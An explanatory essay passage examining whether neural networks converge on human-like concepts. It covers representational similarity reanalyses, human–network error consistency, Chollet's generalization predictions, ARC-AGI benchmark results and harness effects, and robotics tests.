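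### Counting shared neighbours

Like Milano and Nolfi, they counted how many of an item's nearest neighbours two models have in common. Suppose the item is a photograph of a spaniel on a beach, and we look at its three nearest neighbours. For the image network, these are pictures of a labrador on a beach, a spaniel on a lawn and a horse on a beach. For the language model, they are the captions for the same labrador, the same spaniel on the lawn and a poodle at a dog show. The models share two neighbours out of three, so this item scores 2/3. The overall score is the average over all *n* items:

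score = (1/*n*) Σ |*Aₖ*(*i*) ∩ *Bₖ*(*i*)| / *k*

Here *Aₖ*(*i*) and *Bₖ*(*i*) are the *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in the two models. A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both models. Two unrelated models would score about *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, or roughly 0.01 with the ten neighbours and 1,024 items Huh and colleagues used.

The result depends heavily on the number of items to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenLLaMA, a language model, with DINOv2, an image network that learned without captions or labels. With 1,024 items, the score was 0.135, meaning that the two models shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million items, it fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 items. The score for the single nearest neighbour alone fell from 0.058 to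 0.001.

A collection of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia may contain only a handful of cars. An image network and a language model will then both pick the other cars as neighbours of a car, because nothing else in the collection is as similar. In a collection of millions, both models can find closer matches, but the matches differ. The image network can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model can find a caption about the same make of car.

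As the collection grew, the score stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 when both models were image networks or both were language models. The largest collection came from the wider web instead of Wikipedia, which could account for some of the fall for other pairs, but Koepke and colleagues also found a large drop with a million items from Wikipedia alone.

Even 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance for a collection of 15 million, so the two models clearly have something in common. They also still agreed about broad neighbourhoods, since the score stayed roughly stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items at each collection size. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, enough to include most of the cars. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also almost 1%, so the original test measured agreement about broad categories.

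The trend towards closer agreement may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with the image network DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average would have. On tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. The image network was held fixed, so it may have limited the agreement. Larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result, but they all belong to one family.

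### Whether better captions close the gap

A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the language model may have had too little information. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, written by Google's Gemini, for photographs from ImageNet. Longer captions increased the agreement between text and images, but it stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words and remained well below the agreement between two image networks. They conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail but organise it differently.

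The ImageNet measurements are harder to interpret than the neighbour counts. When the researchers compared the distances between all the pictures, text and image models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement found between image networks. When they averaged the pictures in each class, leaving only the differences between classes, the correlation between text and image models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. Within single classes, such as pictures of one breed of dog, text and image models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between image networks. The first two results fit the claim that the models share broad categories and differ over details, but if they differed mainly over details, we would expect the within-class figure to be the lowest.

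One possible explanation is that Gemini wrote each caption from the picture itself, so its captions may contain more of the visual detail that image networks capture than ordinary captions do. Another is that image networks may agree less with one another within a class, which would make 80% of their agreement easier to reach. Either way, the neighbour counts are better evidence that the models differ on details.

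### Neighbours, links and distances

Some of the original evidence for convergence had another weakness. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations have no real similarity. The comparisons use only 1,024 items, but the vectors contain up to about 8,000 numbers, so representations can easily look similar by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs of layers, while two ten-layer models have 100, so the deeper models are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

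Their correction pairs each picture with a randomly chosen caption and calculates the score again, searching through all the layers as before. After many repetitions, they find the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected version of a score *s* is

corrected score = max(0, (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*))

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes zero.

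Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. Before the correction, a common measure that uses the similarities between all items correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. The correlation for a measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore replaced the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement or on how far apart the neighbours are. Their statement that the overall trend largely disappears is a little strong, since 0.45 is still a moderate correlation.

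In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting neighbours is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all 1,024 items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two models share. After correction for chance, this score also rose with the models' capability, so they concluded that convergence is not just local.

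Their measure is less global than it sounds, because the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Those links make up at least half of the network's 1,023 links. This may partly explain why the new measure tracked the neighbour score so closely across the 204 pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

The same researchers then required the models to agree on distances too. Each shared neighbour or link received a weight of

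weight = exp(−|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂| / *t*)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two models and *t* sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when *t* is 1, but only 0.39 when *t* is 0.1. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

| Tolerance *t* | Shared neighbours | Shared links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

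The figures in the first row are roughly what we would get if the lengths typically differed by 17% to 20%. That is a moderate mismatch, and few people would expect two separately trained models to match as precisely as the strictest settings require. A more informative result is that the advantage of capable models shrank as the tolerance became stricter. More capable models match each other better on which items belong together, but there is much less sign that they match better on how far apart the items are.

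The three reanalyses differ as follows.

| | Items compared | What the models share | What they do not share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koepke and colleagues | Up to 15 million | Broad categories | Close neighbours in a large collection |
| Gröger and colleagues | 1,024 | Which items are neighbours | Distances and the overall arrangement |
| You and colleagues | 1,024 | Which items are neighbours, and the links that join the whole set | Distances |

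Much of the dispute is about what counts as "local". Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items make a coarse neighbourhood, so the local agreement that survived correction is agreement about broad categories. The analysis of links used the same 1,024 items, so it can't show whether any of the shared links connect things that are alike in detail. Running it on a million items would show this.

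They also measure different things. Gröger and colleagues test whether agreement grows as models improve, while the tests on larger collections mainly measure how much agreement there is. Text and image models could share a good deal of their overall arrangement without becoming more similar as they improve.

### What the agreement is about

The choice of pictures matters as well as their number. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) identified the pictures that four image networks represented most and least alike. The networks' agreement with language models was up to twice as high for the pictures they represented most alike. The researchers don't yet know what these pictures have in common. They may each show a single familiar object, which would leave a caption less room to describe something else.

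Opinions on the hypothesis differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions controls for chance correlations, but not for a bias that pictures and captions share. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they pay attention to much the same things in both. A text model and an image model might therefore agree because both learned from human choices. This is a weaker claim than convergence on reality itself, but it would still help explain why the models' categories are familiar to us.

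The comparison is informative for the embodiment argument because neither kind of model has a body, so the differences between them must have other causes, such as the kind of data they received. Visual data seems to affect how a network arranges the details, but a network can learn many of the broad categories from text alone.

### Whether networks and people make the same mistakes

When people and networks classify the same pictures, comparing their accuracy says little about whether they work in similar ways. Two observers can each get 80% right and fail on completely different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to measure how far two observers are right and wrong on the same items:

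κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each has 80% accuracy and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ = (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Out of 100 pictures, they are both wrong on eight instead of the four expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on the same pictures.

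The formula only partly corrects for accuracy. Suppose a network gets 95% right and a person gets 70%. The expected agreement is again 68%, but they can agree on at most 75% of pictures, which happens when the person also misses every picture the network gets wrong. The highest possible κ is therefore only about 0.22.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low error consistency reported between people and networks at least partly to differences in accuracy. In data from monkeys' brains, it found an average error consistency (κ) of 0.13 between networks and monkeys, compared with 0.22 between monkeys. By the paper's own measure, decision variable correlation, networks trained on richer datasets matched the monkeys less well.

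### Distortions scaled by human difficulty

Most people and networks recognise clear photographs so well that there are few errors to compare. Researchers therefore distort the pictures, for example by blurring them, lowering the contrast or adding noise. But a blur setting of 10 and a noise setting of 0.35 have no common scale, so a network may look unlike people only because one distortion was harder.

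Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put the distortions on a scale of human difficulty. They converted people's accuracy *a* into log-odds, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and calculated

difficulty score = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

On undistorted pictures, people's log-odds of a correct answer averaged 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduces accuracy to 75%, or log-odds of 1.10, scores (1.10 − 2.14)/0.28 ≈ −3.7, whether it is a blur or a change of contrast. The scores fell into four groups. The researchers set aside the most extreme group, in which people could only guess, and compared people with 31 networks on mild and severe distortions.

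They also measured whether two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, such as calling a blurred cat a dog. Overall, no network was as consistent with people as people were with one another. The gap was smaller for wrong answers under mild distortions, where several networks matched people almost as closely as people matched one another. Some distorted pictures evidently lead people and networks to the same wrong answer.

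Networks trained on pictures and captions together were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks were about as human-like under mild distortions but much less so under severe ones, and their error consistency with people was close to zero with heavy blur or noise. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other, made the least human-like errors under mild distortions but did about as well as the caption-trained networks under severe ones. The paper's introduction swaps the results for convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract agrees with the data.

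Transformers were often more accurate than other networks on clear pictures, so a more accurate network does not always resemble people more closely. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may do well under mild distortions because fine texture and overall shape still indicate the same answer. A network that relies on texture has little information left once blur removes it.

It is less clear that captions made the difference. The networks trained with captions were versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, not current chatbots. The CLIP models had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, while most of the other networks had learned from ImageNet, which is far smaller. The researchers don't claim to have separated the effects of a network's design and its training. The human data are also limited, with four participants for each level of each distortion.

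Xu and colleagues argue that a network with human-like errors is more trustworthy because people can predict its failures. But in the earlier example with a κ of 0.25, a person checking the network's answers would also be wrong on eight of its 20 mistakes, compared with four if their errors were independent.

### Appearance and meaning

Errors show that networks and people differ, but not which features they use. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for these features using a task in which a person picks the odd one out of three pictures. They took 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects from an existing collection. For VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they found the two pictures with the most similar vectors and counted the third as the odd one out.

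They then searched for a short list of dimensions that could predict the choices. Each object gets a score of zero or more on every dimension. To compare two objects, we multiply their scores on each dimension and add the results. In this invented example, a person and a network judge a lemon, a tennis ball and a banana.

| | Person (food, yellow, round) | Network (food, yellow, round) |
|---|---|---|
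| Lemon | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Tennis ball | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Banana | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |

For the person, the lemon and banana have a similarity of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 10, while the lemon and ball score 2, so the ball is the odd one out. For the network, the lemon and ball score 13 and the lemon and banana score 5, so the banana is the odd one out. The person and the network use the same three dimensions but weight them differently.

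Describing the real data took 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts judged whether each dimension reflected meaning, appearance or a mixture. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is food or technology. The network had some of these too, but more of its dimensions reflected either appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or a mixture of the two. The same tendency appeared in four other networks and in a check that used a text model instead of the experts' ratings. VGG-16 also had dimensions for basic shapes, so a network can represent shape even if its answers tend to depend on texture.

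A network's dimension can look like "food" when we inspect its highest-scoring pictures, yet fail to follow the human category across all objects. Mahner and colleagues found that many of the network's dimensions looked human in this way. When they generated new pictures to score as high as possible on a dimension, the pictures fitted the names that people had given it. But when they compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones, the network's were less consistent.

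The task may also exaggerate the difference. A person who groups the lemon with the banana has noticed that the ball is yellow but decided that color matters less. The same person might well choose the lemon and the ball if asked which two would look most alike from across a room. VGG-16 is also an old design, from 2014, and learned only to label photographs.

### Training networks on human judgements

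If networks and people differ mainly in how much weight they give each feature, a fairly simple adjustment should bring networks closer to people. In the invented example, tripling the network's food scores, halving its yellow scores and dividing its round scores by three gives exactly the person's numbers. This adjustment is a linear transformation, which can rescale and combine information the network already has but can't add any.

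Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tried this with real networks in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. They learned a linear transformation from one set of human judgements, and it substantially improved the networks' match with human judgements in two other sets. The networks must therefore have already contained much of the information behind the human judgements, as GPT-4o-mini did before its training on sensory ratings.

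The same study found that larger networks matched people essentially no better than smaller ones, and that architecture made little difference. The training data and the task mattered much more. This complicates the Platonic hypothesis, because networks could become more like one another as they grow without becoming more like us. The networks represented food and animals well, but not objects connected with royalty or sport. Whether something is royal depends on customs that are hard to see in a photograph, so representing this does little to help a network label pictures.

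*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to match human similarity judgements, and included a new set of these judgements called Levels. Xu and colleagues cite it as evidence that closer alignment with people makes networks more robust. Human judgements could plausibly have this effect because they reward a network for grouping a photograph of a dog with other dogs instead of with pictures that share its background. To show that the robustness depends on the judgements coming from people, researchers would need to compare such a network with a copy given the same amount of extra training on another network's judgements.

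Robustness does not seem to bring resemblance in return, since Reznik and colleagues found that adversarial training did not give networks human categories.

### How rough the approximation is

These measurements make the word "approximates" in step 4 more precise. The approximation is better for coarse distinctions than for fine ones. Text and image models largely match in how they separate pictures of cars from pictures of dogs, but they match much less in which two cars they represent as most alike.

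Researchers have tested this less thoroughly for networks and people. The 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements covered 1,854 different objects, so people rarely had to compare two things of the same kind. The judgements show that people and networks weigh appearance and meaning differently across the whole range of objects, but not how either would judge similarity within one kind, such as among photographs of spaniels.

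Error consistency gives some indirect evidence about differences within a category. A person and a network may both recognise most pictures of dogs but find different ones hard. This suggests that they differ on how clear an example of a dog each picture is. But the pictures were distorted, so some of the disagreement may come from how each processes blur or noise.

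## Unfamiliar problems: what the argument predicted and what models have done

Step 5 of the argument is that a learned mapping departs from the human concept on unfamiliar inputs. This step is easier to test than most of the others because Chollet has made specific predictions about it since 2017. Some of them are about tasks he thought a network could not learn from any amount of data.

### Local and extreme generalization

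Chollet distinguishes two ways of dealing with something new. Local generalization means handling inputs close to the training data, such as a pet photographed from a slightly different angle. Extreme generalization means handling a situation that nobody prepared for, with very little or no data about it. In his example for Keras, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few tries. Chapter 19 of Deep Learning with Python places broad generalization between the two and defines it as handling surprises within one domain, as a self-driving car would if it could safely deal with anything on the road.

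Chollet expected deep networks to generalize only locally because he saw a network as a smooth function fitted to samples, which can be trusted only between them. Suppose a small network, made of layers that compute max(0, *Wx* + *b*), learns to square numbers from the examples 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its graph consists of straight pieces, which in the simplest case join the examples. At 2.5 the network gives 6.5, close to the right answer of 6.25. At 10 it continues the last straight piece and gives 44 instead of 100. Thousands more examples between 0 and 3 would make it almost perfect in that range, but its answer at 10 would rise only to about 51. A person who spots the rule can square 10 straight away.

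What lies "between" two examples is harder to define for photographs. Averaging the pixels of two dog pictures gives a double exposure, so a network has to interpolate in its own encoding, where the midpoint may correspond to a plausible third dog. We can't tell by looking at a problem how close it lies to the training data in that encoding, which makes Chollet's prediction difficult to test. A defender could always say after the fact that a success was local. A fair test therefore needs problems designed to be new before any model tried them.

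### Codebases, plans and experiments

In 2017, Chollet imagined a dataset of millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code that engineers wrote for it. He wrote that even with this data, nobody could train a deep network to read a description and generate the codebase. He also wrote that deep networks could not do programming in general, long-term planning or the scientific method, however much data they received.

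The prediction about code has failed. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic described an experiment in which an engineer asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code. The result boots on a laptop and has its own disk, keyboard and network drivers, a login screen and an installer. This is a company's account of one demonstration, and many operating systems have public source code, so it is weak evidence about novelty. Outside tests show that models still fail at a lot of programming, but Chollet had predicted that networks could not do this kind of work at all. On the FrontierCode v1.1 coding benchmark, Artificial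 Analysis (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 56% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 51%.

An eight-day project also requires some long-term planning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects that covers a wider range of work. The next best model in the same table scored 21.3%. Models can evidently do some of the planning, though even the best one in the table still fails at most of these projects.

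The evidence on science comes mainly from the companies that make the models. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model as Fable 5.2, found a new way to predict the structure of the protein shells that deliver gene therapies, and that it accurately modelled 28 of the 34 shells it attempted. These would be contributions to research, but they cover only part of the scientific method, which also includes choosing experiments and working out why one failed.

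### Riddles and sums

The predictions in the current edition of the textbook are about simpler tasks. The textbook says that making models four or five orders of magnitude larger has brought no progress on novelty, sensitivity to wording or exact procedures.

For a few months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of a trick question that compares one kilo of each. Another riddle gives Alice *N* brothers and *M* sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, since Alice is also his sister. According to the textbook, models usually get this right with common values, such as three brothers and two sisters, but soon make mistakes when the numbers change.

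These two riddles are no longer very useful as tests, because a right answer could come from memory or from reasoning. According to the textbook, companies patched the well-known cases by paying people to correct failures. Newer models have also probably been trained on both riddles and explanations of the trick. A better test would be to generate thousands of new family puzzles and check whether accuracy drops when only the names and numbers change.

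For addition, the textbook gives an accuracy of about 70% for language models that don't run code, without naming the models or the length of the numbers. Addition is hard to learn from examples partly because there are 100 million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, so a training set of 500,000 sums covers only 0.5% of them. The answers also change abruptly, which is hard for a smooth function to fit. For example, 4,998 + 1 is 4,999, but 4,999 + 1 is 5,000, so adding one to the first number changes all four digits of the answer.

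People avoid this problem by adding one column at a time. A column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn. A model that writes out its working can do the same, using familiar steps even when the whole sum is new to it. In the textbook's example, 4357 + 8936, the last column gives 7 + 6 = 13, so the model writes 3 and carries 1. The next column gives 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, and two more columns complete the answer, 13,293.

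Errors still accumulate with this method. If a model gets each column right 99.9% of the time, it will get 99.6% of four-column sums right but only about 90% of 100-column sums. It can avoid this problem by writing and running a short program. The textbook excludes models that do this from its 70% figure, which makes sense for judging the network alone. But someone who asks a chatbot for a total gets the answer of the whole system, including any program it runs.

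### Puzzles designed to be new

In 2018 and 2019, Chollet developed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, a test that depends less on memory. Each task shows three or four pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of every pair contains a blue shape next to a grey line, and the second adds the shape's mirror image on the other side. The new grid could have a red shape and a diagonal line. Each task has its own rule, and none requires language or facts learned at school.

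Chollet expects that a reader of his book would easily score above 95%. Base language models, which are trained only to predict text, improved from 0% to around 10% between 2019 and 2025 while growing about 50,000-fold. This gain of less than one percentage point per doubling in scale is his best evidence that scale alone does not help with novelty.

Other approaches did better. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition scored 20% by searching for programs that fitted the examples, and that the best score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 76% at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. Chollet saw this as the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, but also compared it to cracking a code with a supercomputer.

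Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that every task had been solved by at least two people, while reasoning systems scored in single digits. People averaged five minutes per task. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% in that year's competition. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5%.

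Some of this rise may come from practice, although Chollet says that nobody can practise for ARC, "at least in theory", because each task has its own logic. Every task in the first two versions has the same format, so a company could generate large numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, though a new format makes that harder.

### Games without instructions

In March, ARC Prize (2026) introduced such a format, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The test measures whether a player succeeds and how many actions the player needs.

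| | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Above 95% (Chollet's estimate) | 20% (2020) | 88% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every task | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | People can solve every game | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

Scores fell to nearly zero with each new version, which suggests that much of the skill models had gained on one version did not carry over to the next. Scores have also recovered faster each time. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took six months.

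The later ARC-AGI-3 score is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. People often quote a much higher score for Astra, 99.9%, which it got on the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness gives the model a better memory by also preserving its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensing long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

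News reports compared this figure with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a Standard harness score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage did the same. The comparison mixes a change of model with a change of memory, and changing memory alone can have a large effect. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score just by retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations. The like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

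ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses with different settings for how much it reasons before each action.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the better memory, more reasoning made hardly any difference. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty on the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had learned about a game. The human players remembered what they had just tried, so the Provider Adapter harness is closer to their situation in this respect. It is a reasonable test of what Astra can do, but it doesn't give a good measure of Astra's lead over models tested on the Standard harness.

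People can even build the solution into a harness. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into one harness, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. A general-purpose harness with memory and code tools scored 5.2%. Astra's results come from games that are not fully public, which makes this kind of help less likely.

The result hardest to reconcile with step 5 is how little Astra had to explore. On the Provider Adapter harness with maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so people who failed don't make the comparison easier for Astra. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI. Chollet's rocket example also led us to expect a network to need vastly more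 trials than a person.

He could reply by pointing to his textbook, which defines intelligence as the range of new situations a system can handle relative to the information it started with, including its past experience. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so by this definition it might be less intelligent than a person even when it plays better. But step 5 is about whether a system gets unfamiliar cases right, and an answer can be right however much past experience the system had. His objection about cost is also weaker now, because Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the whole set of games, less than the textbook's figure for o3 on a single puzzle.

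### Whether these systems are still fixed mappings

On one reading of this record, the prediction was wrong. Chollet warned that networks break on anything that deviates from their training data. The warning applied to these systems, which are deep networks trained on data, yet they now write large programs and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

His textbook offers another reading. It describes the older systems as static databases and says that everything changed in 2024 with test-time adaptation, or reasoning and learning while working on a problem. In test-time training, the system adjusts some of its weights using the examples in the task. In search, it generates many possible solutions and keeps those that fit. For the mirror-image puzzle, a search system might write a program that flips shapes from left to right, find that it fails on an example with a horizontal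 line, and revise it. Every top entry in the 2024 competition used some form of test-time adaptation. Chollet and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 2025, when systems used feedback to repeatedly refine their solution to a single task. On this account, his criticism was right about networks that answer in a single step, and progress came from building a different kind of system.

Astra's behaviour partly fits this account. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added programs for combat, for moving guards, and for checking its predictions against what it observed. A much smaller open model won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 by similarly treating each game as a coding problem. Chollet has long recommended combining networks with a search for programs, so he deserves some credit for the diagnosis.

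But a system that reasons at length can still contain a fixed mapping. While a language model works on an answer, its weights usually stay the same, and only the text it receives changes as it adds its own words. Applying one function *f* over and over gives

*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀), *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁), *s*₃ = *f*(*s*₂), …

where *s*₀ is the problem and each later *s* includes the work so far. This is how 200 familiar columns can solve 100 million sums. A fixed mapping can therefore solve an unfamiliar problem if it can break it into familiar steps and choose the right ones. Chollet thinks people do something similar. According to his kaleidoscope hypothesis, nothing we meet is entirely without precedent, and intelligence recombines a fairly small stock of abstractions. He also wrote that language models are entirely incapable of combining what they know in this way, and this is hard to reconcile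 with Astra's results.

The 96.7% score with reasoning effort set to none also fits the second reading poorly. Astra did not deliberate at length and no change to its weights was reported, so the record of the game so far seems to have been enough for it to adapt. This is still adaptation during use, but the textbook had dismissed learning from examples in the prompt as fetching functions memorised in training. If those functions are general enough for a model to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game with them, the dismissal loses most of its meaning.

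The second reading is strongest as the narrower prediction that a network with fixed weights will fail on new kinds of problem if it has to answer at once and can't check its work. The results for base language models support this. But defenders of step 5 who exclude every system that reasons, searches or remembers are no longer talking about the systems most people use. The important question about those systems is whether they can detect and correct a wrong first answer in time.

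Neither reading gives embodiment a large role. Models improved at these tasks through more training, memory and tools, without acquiring bodies. ARC-AGI-3 does require a player to act and observe the results. Being able to do this is one advantage of having a body, but a simulated game allows it too.

### From puzzles to physical things

Success on puzzles, mathematics and code is weak evidence that a model has learned sensory concepts, because these tasks depend little on the senses. An ARC grid is an array of exact colour codes, so nothing in it is blurred, half hidden or badly lit. Feedback is also unusually clear, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Concepts such as "ripe" and "slippery" are much less clearly defined, and a mistake such as squeezing a peach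 too hard can't be undone.

Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but failed most of the counting questions in HumanSightBench. It also scored only 29.8% on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images.

In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's claim that the model outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots and improved even on robot tasks it had never explicitly trained for. Anthropic also showed the model controlling real robots as they unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. If outside testers confirm these results, general training can carry over to physical control more easily than we would expect from the embodiment explanation. But controlling an arm from camera images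 doesn't require a concept of how anything feels.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A production line keeps objects and surroundings fairly constant, so this mostly tests local generalization. Chollet prefers the "Woz test", in which a robot must enter a random kitchen and make coffee. That would test broad generalization, although a robot might pass by recognising cups and machines without knowing much about heat or weight.

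A test of sensory concepts would use objects whose important properties are hard to see, such as sealed cartons that may be full or empty, or plates that may be greasy. A robot would first predict how each object will behave when lifted or tilted. It would then handle a few of them and predict how new ones will behave. Researchers could compare it with people allowed the same number of touches, and with a copy of the robot's model that receives a written description of each touch instead of the sensor readings. If the copy did as well as the original, written descriptions would have been enough for the task. If it did worse however detailed the descriptions were, that would be evidence for the embodiment explanation that grid puzzles cannot provide.

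## What follows for relying on a network in open-ended settings

A working kitchen will sooner or later contain something that wasn't in a robot's test set of cartons and plates, however well the robot did on that test. According to step 6, people should not trust a network in open-ended settings like this one, where nobody can list or sample the cases beforehand.

### The error rate in use

Let *q* be the share of cases that are unfamiliar to the network. If *e*ᵢₙ is its error rate on familiar cases and *e*ₒᵤₜ its error rate on unfamiliar ones, then

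error rate in use = (1 − *q*) × *e*ᵢₙ + *q* × *e*ₒᵤₜ

Suppose *e*ᵢₙ is 1% and *e*ₒᵤₜ is 40%. If 2% of cases are unfamiliar, the network makes errors about 1.8% of the time, and few users would notice the difference from 1%. If 20% are unfamiliar, the same network makes errors 8.8% of the time.

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it measures only *e*ᵢₙ, which may be a poor guide to *e*ₒᵤₜ. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks that made predictions about a board, where the right prediction depended on the board's history. Their average error on naturally occurring histories was less than one-thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set, but on some specially constructed histories they misplaced about a quarter of the predicted probability.

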